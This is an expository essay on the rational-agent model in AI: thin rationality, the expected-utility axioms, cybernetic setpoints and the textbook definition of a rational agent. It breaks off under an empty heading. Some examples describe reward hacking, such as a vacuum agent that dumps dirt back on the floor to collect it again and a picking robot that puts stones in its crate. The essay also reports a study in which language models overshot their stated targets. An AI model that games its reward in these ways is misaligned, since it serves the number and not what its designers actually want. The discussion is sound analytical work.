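# The rational-agent model in artificial intelligence and why it leaves the objective open

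## Rational choice without a judgement of ends

In economics, decision theory and artificial intelligence, a rational agent is a person or machine that picks, from the actions open to it, the one that best serves its objective given what it believes. The objective can be profit, a won game of chess or a taller heap of sand. AI researchers usually define intelligence along these lines. They give a system an objective and consider the system more intelligent the better it achieves that objective. AI researchers took this definition from economics and decision theory, along with a view of rationality that covers the choice of means but not of ends. What this omission implies matters for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal.

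This view is usually called thin rationality. An agent is rational in the thin sense if its preferences are consistent and its choices serve them, whatever the preferences are for. The label goes back to the social theorist Jon Elster. In an essay on Elster's work, Mongin (1991) contrasts the thin theory, in which rationality is consistency, with a broad theory that "comes close to a theory of the true and the right".

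### Preferences taken as given

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume called reason the "slave of the passions". He argued that a person who would rather see the world end than suffer a scratched finger makes no error of reason, unless the preference rests on a false belief or the person chooses means that won't work. Economists follow a similar rule in practice, taking preferences as given and studying what people do with limited means. Lionel Robbins (1932) called economics "entirely neutral between ends". In his example, when a preacher converts a community of pleasure-seekers to asceticism, vineyard rents fall and the rents of quarries that supply church stone rise, but the economist analyses the converts with the same categories as before.

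*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a textbook chapter on the foundations of economics, applies the rule to Peter, who prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to a portion of carrots. Under the economist's model, that preference alone is not irrational. Peter is irrational if he also prefers health to illness, because the two preferences then conflict. *Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011) argues, however, that an analysis of means and ends which ignores the ends is less neutral than it appears, and that Robbins could ignore them only by concentrating on minimizing cost.

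Philosophers disagree more widely about what reason requires. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, report that most followers of Hume accept some demand for coherence among a person's attitudes but allow no rational criticism of an individual end. Kantians think that reason ultimately binds people to the moral law. Aristotelians hold that deliberation aims at acting well, as a virtuous person would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) uses two everyday cases to distinguish incoherence from acting against strong reasons. Someone who intends to buy groceries today and believes that this means getting on the bike now, but doesn't intend to get on it, is incoherent. Someone who stakes their life savings on a horse race may be coherent, and the complaint is that they have strong reasons not to. Thin rationality covers the complaint about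 the shopper but not the one about the gambler, provided the gambler's beliefs and preferences fit together.

The best-known case against the view that rational preferences need only be coherent comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit and is quoted in *Examples of irrational desires* (2007). A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about any that will fall on a future Tuesday. When planning ahead, he would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs, and he can rank every prospect. *Examples of irrational desires* calls the preference ad hoc because it treats like cases differently for no reason. A defender of thin rationality can answer that the man does care about his pain once Tuesday arrives, so his preferences are inconsistent over time. But that answer faults him for changing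 his mind, whereas the charge of arbitrariness applies to what he already prefers on Monday. Even *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* grants that such a preference seems irrational however well it fits with his others.

### Four axioms and a theorem

"Consistent" needs an exact meaning before anyone can build on it, and the standard one comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. Their objects of preference are lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with probability one. They placed four conditions on an agent's preferences:

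- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it finds C at least as good as A.
- Independence: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves that order as it was.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

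The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and starts out holding A. It pays a small fee to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. It now holds A again but has paid three fees, and a trader can repeat the cycle. The argument relies only on the agent's own preferences, so it applies whatever A, B and C are.

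The other three conditions are easier to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions completeness by asking whether a rational person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Continuity implies that a person who prefers ten dollars to nothing, and nothing to death, will accept some small enough chance of death for the ten dollars. People take such risks when they cross roads to pick up money, though the implication sounds implausible at first.

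In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais raised the most famous objection, which is to independence. Suppose one ticket is drawn from a hundred, and people can choose between a sure $2,400 and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many take the sure sum. When the choice is instead between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest, many prefer the chance of $2,500. The two offers differ only in 66 tickets, which pay $2,400 under either option in the first offer and nothing under either option in the second. Writing u for utility, taking the sure sum requires 0.34u($2,400) to exceed 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), and taking the chance of $2,500 requires the opposite. No assignment of utilities fits both choices, though people who make them do not seem foolish. Thin rationality therefore places quite strict limits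 on the form of people's preferences, even though it places few on what they want.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, a rule giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. To find a lottery's expected utility, multiply each outcome's number by its probability and add up the results. The function is unique except that one may multiply every number by the same positive constant and add any constant to all of them. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) wrote a proof that the program Lean 4 checks step by step.

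The theorem shows that the agent behaves *as if* it were maximizing expected utility. The agent need not calculate anything, and it is not trying to obtain utility, which is only a numerical summary of preferences it already has. The axioms do not limit what the agent prefers. They concern only lotteries, probabilities and an order, so an agent that ranks outcomes by the number of bottle tops can satisfy them as well as one that ranks outcomes by human welfare.

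It is hard to apply the transitivity axiom while staying entirely indifferent to what an agent prefers. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, which seems to violate transitivity. Jack can reply that "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" are different outcomes, and if they are counted separately, the cycle disappears. If every such relabelling is fair, nobody can ever break the axiom. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* adopts the philosopher John Broome's remedy, which is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. But that rule requires a prior view about which preferences are rational, which the formal theory was supposed to do without. The axioms therefore depend on a judgement from outside the theory, though a view about which differences may matter is much more limited than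 a view about which outcomes are good.

### Three holidays

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how preferences determine utilities. A traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. The values at the two ends of the scale are arbitrary, so we can set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. To place Bangkok, we offer the traveller a choice between a guaranteed trip there and a lottery between the other two cities, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the two options. If this happens at a chance of 3/4, the lottery's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. Since the traveller finds Bangkok as good as the lottery, u(Bangkok) = 3/4.

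We can now use the number to predict other choices. The traveller will choose Bangkok over a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff, which is worth 0.6, but will choose the lottery if the chance is 80 per cent, which makes it worth 0.8.

Replacing u with 10u + 5 changes no choice. Amsterdam becomes 5, Bangkok 12.5 and Cardiff 15. The 60 per cent lottery is now worth 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11, still less than Bangkok, and the 80 per cent lottery is worth 13, still more. Every gap between options is ten times larger, but the preferences are the same, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day was hotter. Squaring the original utilities keeps the three cities in order but does change a choice, because it lowers Bangkok to about 0.56, below the 60 per cent lottery's value of 0.6.

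A second traveller has the reverse preferences, with utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 1/4 for Bangkok and 0 for Cardiff. This traveller has the same break-even lottery as the first but makes the opposite choice everywhere else. Offered Bangkok or the lottery with a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff, they gamble, because the 40 per cent chance of Amsterdam is worth 0.4 to them and Bangkok only 0.25. Both travellers satisfy all four axioms. More generally, if an agent's preferences fit the axioms, the reverse preferences do too, with the utility function multiplied by minus one. By the thin standard, an agent that works to cure a disease and an agent with the reverse preferences that works to spread it are equally rational.

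### Acting step by step

Most AI systems act many times, and researchers describe them with a loop. At each step, the agent receives an observation and performs an action. The environment, which is everything that receives the agent's actions, then returns a new observation, often with a number called the reward. The history is the record of observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, for every history.

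Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, make the link to lotteries explicit. A policy and an environment together fix a probability for every possible history, so an agent that picks a policy is in effect picking a lottery whose prizes are whole histories. All it needs in addition is a way to score them. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, the usual score is the expected discounted return:

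E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The textbook chapter *Reinforcement learning* illustrates the return with a penguin that receives a reward of 1 for landing on a fish, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Suppose a similar penguin has two steps and a choice of two routes. The left route gives one fish immediately and nothing afterwards, for a return of 1. The right route gives nothing at first and then, with probability 0.6, two fish for a reward of 2. Its expected return is 0.9 × (0.6 × 2) = 1.08, so the better policy is to go right. If γ is 0.8 and the rewards and probabilities stay the same, the expected return on the right falls to 0.96, and the better policy is to go left. The discount factor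 is therefore part of the objective, and whoever sets it has decided something about ends, even if it looks like a technical setting.

A discounted return is a utility function over histories that takes the form of a sum with one term for each step. The reward hypothesis is the claim that all goals fit this form, in that they can be well thought of as maximizing expected cumulative reward.

### Wish, measure, utility and reward

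In the economist's model, the person who chooses is also the person whose preferences count. Bowling and colleagues point out that in AI practice, a designer often has the purpose and a separate agent does the maximizing. "The objective" can then refer to any of four things.

When a grower builds a robot to pick strawberries, the designer's wish is what the grower actually wants, including a good crop, plants that will bear again next year, nobody hurt, and much that the grower has never put into words. The performance measure is the standard the grower uses to judge the robot, such as kilograms of ripe, undamaged fruit a day. It belongs to an outside observer, and the robot may have no access to it. The reward signal is a number the robot receives at each step, perhaps one point whenever a scale under the crate registers another ten grams. The utility function represents the robot's own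 preferences over outcomes, if those preferences are consistent enough for one to exist.

Any two of the wish, the measure, the reward and the robot's preferences can differ. A robot that strips the plants bare may score well on the measure but act against the wish. Putting stones in the crate raises the reward without improving the score on the measure. A robot trained in a field where everything red was a strawberry might come to prefer red objects in general, and its reward record from that field would be the same as if it preferred only strawberries. None of these mismatches means that the robot has failed to be rational in the thin sense.

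Of the four, the utility function is the hardest to observe, because an observer can infer preferences from choices only by also knowing the chooser's beliefs. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates this with the last act of *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo drinks poison when he could still elope with Juliet, and an observer who inferred preferences from behaviour alone would conclude that he preferred death to eloping. But Romeo did not know that Juliet was alive. A grower who finds stones in the crate has the same difficulty, because the robot may prefer weight to fruit, or it may have mistaken the stones for strawberries.

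## Purpose as a setpoint in cybernetics

Von Neumann and Morgenstern described an agent by its preferences. A year earlier, in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) had treated a purpose as a final condition that an animal or machine reaches by correcting its own errors, without mentioning preferences. Their essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

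In the cybernetic account, a machine's objective can be as simple as a number on a dial. Anyone can change that number without changing how the rest of the machine works.

### Negative feedback from a goal

Rosenblueth and colleagues treated the thing they were studying as a closed box and looked only at what went in and what came out. They then sorted behaviour by a series of divisions:

- Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone.
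- Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and otherwise random.
- Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the strike, while a target-seeking torpedo corrects its course all the way.
- Feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows a source wherever it goes, but a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is about to be.

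People make clocks for a purpose, but a clock doesn't count as purposeful because its movement doesn't tend towards a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo's own operation does tend towards one, regardless of why the navy uses it.

This feedback is negative, meaning the gap between the present state and the goal controls the output, and the output shrinks the gap. Engineers had used the technique since antiquity. *The Things We Do* describes the water clock of Ktesibios, which kept its vessel at a constant level in much the same way as a modern flush toilet. Rosenblueth and colleagues added the claim that purpose, in a machine or an animal, is this kind of feedback. Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had a bad reputation because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. A feedback loop avoids this problem because the present gap causes the action.

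### A thermostat's arithmetic

Take a thermostat that measures the temperature once per step and closes half the gap to its setpoint, the target value it acts to restore:

next temperature = current + 0.5 × (setpoint − current)

Starting at 10 degrees with a setpoint of 20, the house warms to 15, 17.5 and then 18.75. If someone turns the dial to 30, the house warms from 10 to 20, 25 and then 27.5. The sensor, the heater and the factor of 0.5 are the same in both cases. A better controller might close three-quarters of the gap at each step for either setpoint, as long as the heater is strong enough. The equation has separate terms for how well the device controls the temperature and which temperature it aims for.

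A badly tuned loop can have a goal and still miss it. Suppose the device can also cool the house, and someone replaces 0.5 with 2.5. With the setpoint at 20, the temperature now goes from 10 to 35, then to −2.5, then to 53.75. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this kind of failure to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback.

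Now return the factor to 0.5 and let the house lose one degree per step:

next temperature = current + 0.5 × (setpoint − current) − 1

With the setpoint at 20, the house warms from 10 to 14, 16, 17 and 17.5, and settles at 18. At 18 the gap is 2, so the heater adds the one degree that the house loses.

This thermostat doesn't maximize the utility function an observer might credit it with, one that is highest at 20 degrees and falls with distance from it. Holding the house at 20 would take one degree of heating per step, the same as holding it at 18, so a maximizer with the same heater would add three degrees once and one degree per step from then on. The thermostat stays at 18 because its rule produces no heat when the error is zero. An observer who said instead that it prefers 18 would have to revise that preference when the weather changed, because the house settles at 16 if the heat loss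 doubles. Engineers usually correct the shortfall by adding a term that builds up for as long as the error lasts.

### Targets that keep an organism alive

The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the term homeostasis for the body's regulation of its own temperature, blood sugar and similar quantities. In the late 1940s, the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built a machine he named the homeostat after Cannon's term. It had four linked units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position sent a current to the others. Whenever a magnet swung outside fixed limits, a switch kept changing that unit's connections, in effect at random, until the magnets stayed within their limits. The machine thus reached, by trial and error, a stable arrangement that Ashby had not designed.

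Ashby used the term essential variables for quantities that an organism must keep within limits to live. At a conference in 1952, he described an organism's fundamental task as keeping itself alive, but he compared this to keeping a ship's dials within a certain range. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on purpose in biology, objects that the dials have nothing to do with whether the ship continues to exist. The objection is too strong for a dial that shows boiler pressure, but the general point holds. An animal whose body regulated itself to 60 degrees would die, whereas a thermostat set to 30 lasts about as long as one set to 20. Ashby chose the homeostat's limits, and it would have survived a magnet outside them.

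An organism's targets can also change. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early cybernetics text, notes Cannon's observation that demands on the body can alter the value it maintains. Survival limits how far these targets can move, but no comparable limit applies to the setting of an engineered device.

Some recent work tries to give artificial agents targets like those of organisms. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), simulated agents earn reward by returning to their setpoints, and a poor internal state can make it harder for them to look after themselves. The paper describes such targets as "not arbitrarily defined", because the agent's viability depends on them. In a simulation, though, the programmer also decides what counts as viability.

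### Whose purpose it is

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor argued that the purposes Rosenblueth and colleagues found in machines lay in the observer's description. If a clock happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Day, it has reached a final condition that matches an event in time, so by their definition the breakdown was its goal. A roulette wheel weighted on one side would also be purposeful. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly relying on human purposes.

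Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object". They accepted the weighted roulette wheel and widened their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, which also covers the compass needle. They insisted that observers must be able to recognize purpose from the act itself, without speculating about what is inside the object. Their example was a car that follows a man down a road to run him over. They argued that the analysis of the car's behaviour is much the same whether a person or a mechanism is steering.

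That insistence left them more exposed to Taylor's objections than necessary. Wimsatt, in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observes that these objections, and similar ones by others, apply mainly to the assumption that the box must stay closed. A simple experiment from outside the box is enough to rule out the clock, because its hands stay where they are pushed, whereas a thermostat responds to a cold draught. The weighted wheel is harder to rule out because it swings back after a push. But it lacks a signal that measures the error and draws on a separate supply of energy to correct it, and an engineer can check for one by opening the box.

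A form of Taylor's doubt remains, because finding a setpoint in a device doesn't settle whose purpose it is. Nahas cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who complained that cybernetics confused serving a purpose with carrying one out. The householder wants to be warm, and the thermostat's setpoint serves that wish. If the householder goes away for the winter and forgets to turn the dial down, the loop works as well as before.

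### The purpose put into the machine

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered what happens when the setting is wrong and the machine is fast. He rejected the common belief that people can always control a machine because they made it. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training.

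Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from making unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive. He concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The computer scientist Stuart Russell later used this warning in his critique of AI.

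In Wiener's account, the danger has two parts, a wrong purpose and too little time to intervene. His example of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom won't stop fetching water, involves both. Someone with a badly set thermostat usually faces only the first, because the house warms slowly and the dial is easy to reach.

The bottle factory also shows how a setpoint differs from an open-ended objective. Suppose it can make 5,000 bottles a day and sells 1,000. If it is run for maximum output, it has 720,000 unsold bottles after 180 days. If it is run to keep 10,000 bottles in stock, it reaches that level within three days and then makes 1,000 a day. Past the setpoint, each extra bottle moves stock further from the target. Satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard, also sets a limit on how much is enough, but it is a rule for when to stop searching.

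A bounded target does not guarantee a sensible result, since the owner may set the stock level at ten million bottles. Setpoints are also not cleanly separate from utility functions, because a function that peaks at 10,000 bottles and falls on both sides is as valid a utility function as one that always rises. An agent that maximized the peaked function might spend a great deal on recounting the warehouse to make sure no bottle was missing.

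### Homeostatic rewards and their tests

Reinforcement learning leaves the choice of reward to the designer. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) proposes deriving the reward from the agent's internal state. The agent's drive is the distance between that state and its setpoint, and its reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls. If the setpoint for water is 10 and the agent is at 6, drinking 3 units cuts the drive from 4 to 1 and earns a reward of 3. Drinking another 3 takes the agent to 12, so the drive rises from 1 to 2 and the reward is −1.

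Maximizing this reward amounts to staying close to the setpoint. Write d₀ for the initial distance and d₁, d₂ and so on for the later ones. For an agent that ends up at its setpoint, the discounted total of its rewards works out as

d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

The agent can't change d₀, so it maximizes its reward by minimizing the discounted sum of later distances. With γ at 0.9, an agent that starts 4 units away and closes the whole distance in one step earns 4, while one that takes two steps of 2 units each earns 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. Without discounting (γ = 1), both would earn 4, and the agent would gain nothing by closing the distance sooner.

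Unlike the simple thermostat, such an agent can plan ahead. In a simulation that Yoshida and colleagues describe, an animal hears a bell before each spell of cold. It learns to shiver at the bell, and the added warmth offsets the coming drop in temperature.

The designer must also choose how the objective treats values above and below the setpoint. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) contrasts the standard version, which penalizes distance from the setpoint in both directions, with one that penalizes only a shortfall. In the bottle factory, the standard version would reward a manager with 11,000 bottles for smashing a thousand of them to get closer to the target. If only a shortfall is penalized, a sated agent has no reason to make itself hungry again.

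Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can keep to bounded targets given in words. They gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, a set of control tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per model. In the simplest homeostatic task, the model had to keep one level near a target. At each step it chose how many units to add, and the level then changed randomly by between −5 and +3, so adding one unit per step was enough on average. The model earned one point for each unit it added. But when the level was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points per step for every unit of distance, so it lost 110 points a step if the level was 11 units too high. Other tasks involved two levels at once, two goods with diminishing returns, or a resource that regrew faster if the model left more of it.

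The models received the rules, their past actions and the resulting rewards. Some runs went well throughout. In many others, the models behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then drifted, long before the history filled their context windows. Some pushed a level well past its target or neglected one objective for another, and some fell into repeating their earlier actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose liken this drift to a runaway optimizer, but allow that the escalation may be a kind of self-imitation, in which a model copies its recent outputs. They identified the patterns partly by reading the logs, and both models are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The results still show that stating a setpoint to an agent is different from building one in. A thermostat uses its setpoint to calculate every action, whereas these models could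 describe the target correctly and still act as if more were always better.

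## How the economic agent became the textbook AI agent

A thermostat has a single number to correct, but in the 1950s AI researchers wanted programs that could prove theorems and play chess, where the distance to the goal is rarely a number. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described a general method in a paper on their General Problem Solver (GPS), published in Computers and Automation in 1959. A goal in GPS describes the object that the program has to produce and does not involve utility. Utility entered AI over the following decades, and its role changed. Economists had used it to summarize choices that people already make, whereas AI designers began to specify it first and derive the choices from it.

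### Goals as tests

GPS works with objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. The problem is to get from the current position to one where the opponent's king is in checkmate.

The program's main method is means-ends analysis. It compares the current object with the goal object, picks the most important difference and looks for an operator that affects it. If the operator doesn't apply yet, making it apply becomes a subgoal. Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrated this with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can change, but the car needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent needs a telephone to ask the shop for one.

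GPS's rules for logic can solve a small problem in the same way. Suppose it starts with "the shop is open or the light is off" and must reach "if the light is on, the shop is open". The main difference is that one is an "or" sentence and the other an "if" sentence. One rule changes the connective and gives "if the shop is closed, the light is off". A second rule swaps the halves of an "if" sentence and negates both, which gives the target sentence. Like a thermostat, GPS reduces a gap, but it can also introduce a new difference to remove a harder one, as when the first rule turned "open" into "closed" and the second turned it back.

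Newell, Shaw and Simon called the program general because its methods are separate from the subject matter. A person has to supply the objects, the operators and the problem. Newell and Simon (1976) later described this division more abstractly, saying that to state a problem is to supply a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can test for checkmate, but no known method generated only winning moves, so a program had to search. Its intelligence goes into searching for a solution that passes the test supplied with the problem.

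### The principle of rationality

In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980), the first president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, proposed a way to describe a machine without mentioning its program. An observer lists what the machine knows, what its goals are and what it can do, then predicts its behaviour from one law. Newell called this law the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. People predict one another this way when they expect a friend who knows about cars to fix one.

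The principle does not define a best action. If two actions both lead to the goal, the agent selects both as acceptable. Newell added that an agent with two goals prefers an action that achieves both. When no action does, the agent needs preferences between the goals, and when outcomes are uncertain, it needs something like a calculation of expected value.

Newell recognized that these additions led towards decision theory, but he didn't want to adopt it fully. He thought that assuming an agent has complete preferences over every combination of outcomes "abandons the enterprise", because the preferences would determine every choice directly, and the agent's knowledge of how actions lead to goals would no longer explain those choices.

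Newell preferred to accept that the principle sometimes gives no prediction. His example was Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess's lover must open one of two doors. She knows which door hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival whom he would have to marry. She signals a door and he opens it, but the story ends without revealing what is behind it. Newell argued that even a complete account of her knowledge would not predict her signal, and he attributed this to the princess's dilemma rather than to a flaw in the theory. A decision theorist would say that the account lacks her utilities, meaning how bad she finds each way of losing him.

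### What a goal leaves out

A more ordinary trip shows what utilities add. Suppose a traveller wants to catch a train. A taxi costs $40 and gets there in time on 95 per cent of days, and a bus costs $15 and gets there in time on 80 per cent. Newell's basic principle doesn't determine which to take, because the traveller doesn't know that either will lead to the goal. A traveller who always chose the option likelier to succeed would take the taxi however much it cost.

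Suppose instead that catching the train is worth $100 to the traveller, and that each dollar counts equally. The taxi then has an expected value of 0.95 × $100 − $40 = $55, and the bus has one of 0.8 × $100 − $15 = $65, so the traveller should take the bus. If catching the train is worth $300, the values are $245 for the taxi and $225 for the bus, so the traveller should take the taxi. The taxi becomes the better choice when catching the train is worth more than about $167. The right choice therefore depends on how much catching the train is worth, which the goal of catching it doesn't specify.

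Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, made this complaint about AI in general. Goals, as AI researchers typically used them, specify what is desired but not how the alternatives compare. Doyle thought Newell's principle gave almost as little basis for choosing among alternatives as a rule that lets a reasoner draw any logically sound conclusion, however useless. He argued that AI should give economic rationality as large a role as logic. But he also saw an advantage in goals, because they focus an agent's reasoning, while utilities for endlessly many conceivable circumstances do not.

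AI researchers had used decision theory before. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz point out in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* that the two fields share a founder, von Neumann, who helped develop both utility theory and the computer. Some early programs for medical diagnosis used probabilities and utilities. Many AI researchers then lost interest, partly because they thought the calculations were hopelessly hard and the theory was too limited to express what human experts know. An exception was Feldman's work on planning for a hungry monkey in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II* (1977), which used a utility function to compare strategies by their reliability, the complexity of their steps and the value of the goal.

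Interest in decision theory had revived by 1988, when *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, by Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, surveyed what the theory could offer. Researchers had moved from toy problems to medicine, business and aerospace, where information is incomplete and mistakes can have serious consequences. A diagnostic program, for instance, has to work out which disease is most probable and also decide whether another test is worth its cost.

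In this work, the utilities still described preferences that somebody already had. As Henrion and colleagues describe it, a decision analyst asks people for simple judgements about probabilities and preferences, then combines them into advice on a complex decision. A patient who dreads surgery, for example, can tell the analyst so. Asking doesn't work with an autonomous robot, because it has no preferences until somebody builds them in.

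### The definition in the textbook

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, presented AI as the science of designing agents. They defined an ideal rational agent as one that does whatever it expects to maximize its performance measure, given everything it has perceived so far and whatever knowledge its designer built in. In symbols, the agent picks the action a that maximizes

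Σ P(o | a, percepts, knowledge) × M(o)

Here o is a possible outcome, P is its probability and M is the performance measure. The agent's percepts and knowledge affect P but don't determine M, which has to come from somewhere else.

The definition concerns expected success. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door falling from an airliner. He acted rationally because he could not have foreseen the accident. Someone who crosses a busy road without looking acts irrationally, even though they saw no truck, because looking first would have improved their expected performance.

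Russell and Norvig considered setting M by asking the agent how satisfied it is. But some agents couldn't answer, and others would deceive themselves, as people do when they fail to get something and then say they never wanted it. Russell and Norvig therefore insisted on a measure "imposed by some authority", meaning a standard set by outside observers. They left open who the authority should be.

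Russell and Norvig's example of a vacuum-cleaning agent shows how much depends on the measure. If the authority counts the dirt collected, a clever agent may bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up. The authority wants a clean floor, but that is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt. They warned in a footnote that "you often get what you ask for", a point that Russell later made central to his critique of AI.

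Some invented numbers make the difference exact. Suppose a floor has ten units of dirt on it, and a machine needs one hour to clean the floor and one hour to spread the dirt out again. Over an eight-hour shift, it could follow either of two routines:

| Routine | Dirt collected | Hours that end with a clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean once, then stop | 10 units | 8 |
| Clean and spread in turn, stop after the fourth cleaning | 40 units | 5 |

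A rational cleaning machine scored on how much dirt it collects will dump the dirt back on the floor and collect it again. The same machine, with the same sensors, knowledge and abilities, will clean once if it is scored on hours of clean floor. Russell and Norvig also mention a measure that gives top marks to an agent that cleans well and goes windsurfing at the weekend, and their definition of rationality applies to that measure unchanged.

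An exercise at the end of the chapter gives a complete measure for a simulated cleaner: 100 points for each piece of dirt, minus 1 for each action, and minus 1,000 if the agent switches itself off away from home. This measure determines choices that "clean up and go home" leaves open. Suppose the agent is at home and knows that the last piece of dirt lies 55 squares straight ahead. Fetching it takes 55 moves out, one action to suck it up, two turns and 55 moves back, or 113 actions in total. The agent would lose 113 points to gain 100, so a rational agent leaves the dirt. If the exercise gave 200 points for each piece, the agent would fetch it.

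Other examples in the chapter involve choices that people might dispute. An English tutoring program has to maximize the student's score on a test. An automated taxi has to balance safety, speed, comfort, the law and profit. Russell and Norvig explain that a utility function can specify the trade-off between speed and safety. But the passenger, the taxi's owner and a cyclist in the next lane might each want a different trade-off.

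### Utility written in advance

The traveller who ranked Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam had preferences before anyone put numbers on them. An economist could infer that u(Bangkok) was 3/4 from the lotteries the traveller accepted and refused. If the traveller's next choice didn't fit, the economist would have to revise the number or question the model. By contrast, a programmer writing a booking system might type in 3/4 for Bangkok. Because the system's bookings all follow from that number, they can't show that it is wrong, and the customer has to point out any error.

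This reversal is the main change AI made to the economic agent. Doyle noted that people regard natural agents as simply having preferences, whereas an artificial agent's preferences may be "the result of design rather than a matter of interpretation". He listed several reasons these preferences can differ from the designer's. The designer may make an error, or the implementation may distort what the designer meant. The designer may also want the difference, as when one person builds two programs to compete with each other. An agent may also change its preferences with experience.

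The reversal also changes the role of the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms. Economists can test them against people's behaviour, and people sometimes violate them, as Allais showed. If a designer gives every outcome a number and builds a machine that always maximizes the expected number, the machine's preferences satisfy the axioms whatever the numbers are. The axioms therefore don't help the designer choose between rewarding dirt collected and rewarding a clean floor.

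The designer also has a larger task than the economist, who can limit the analysis to choices that people actually face. The designer's function has to rank everything the machine might bring about, and anything it omits has no effect on the machine's choices. If the booking system scores only the city and the price, it will book a flight with three changes to save the customer a dollar.

Economists also write utility functions first when they build models, for instance to predict how a tax will affect spending. But such a function is a hypothesis about people, and data on what they buy can count against it. The textbook definition doesn't require a machine to contain its performance measure. As Russell and Norvig observe, a calculator can find square roots correctly without explicitly representing the standard by which people judge it. The people who build or test the calculator still need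 that standard. So the utility function, which had been a way to describe choices, became a part of the design that somebody has to specify.

### Simon's gun for hire

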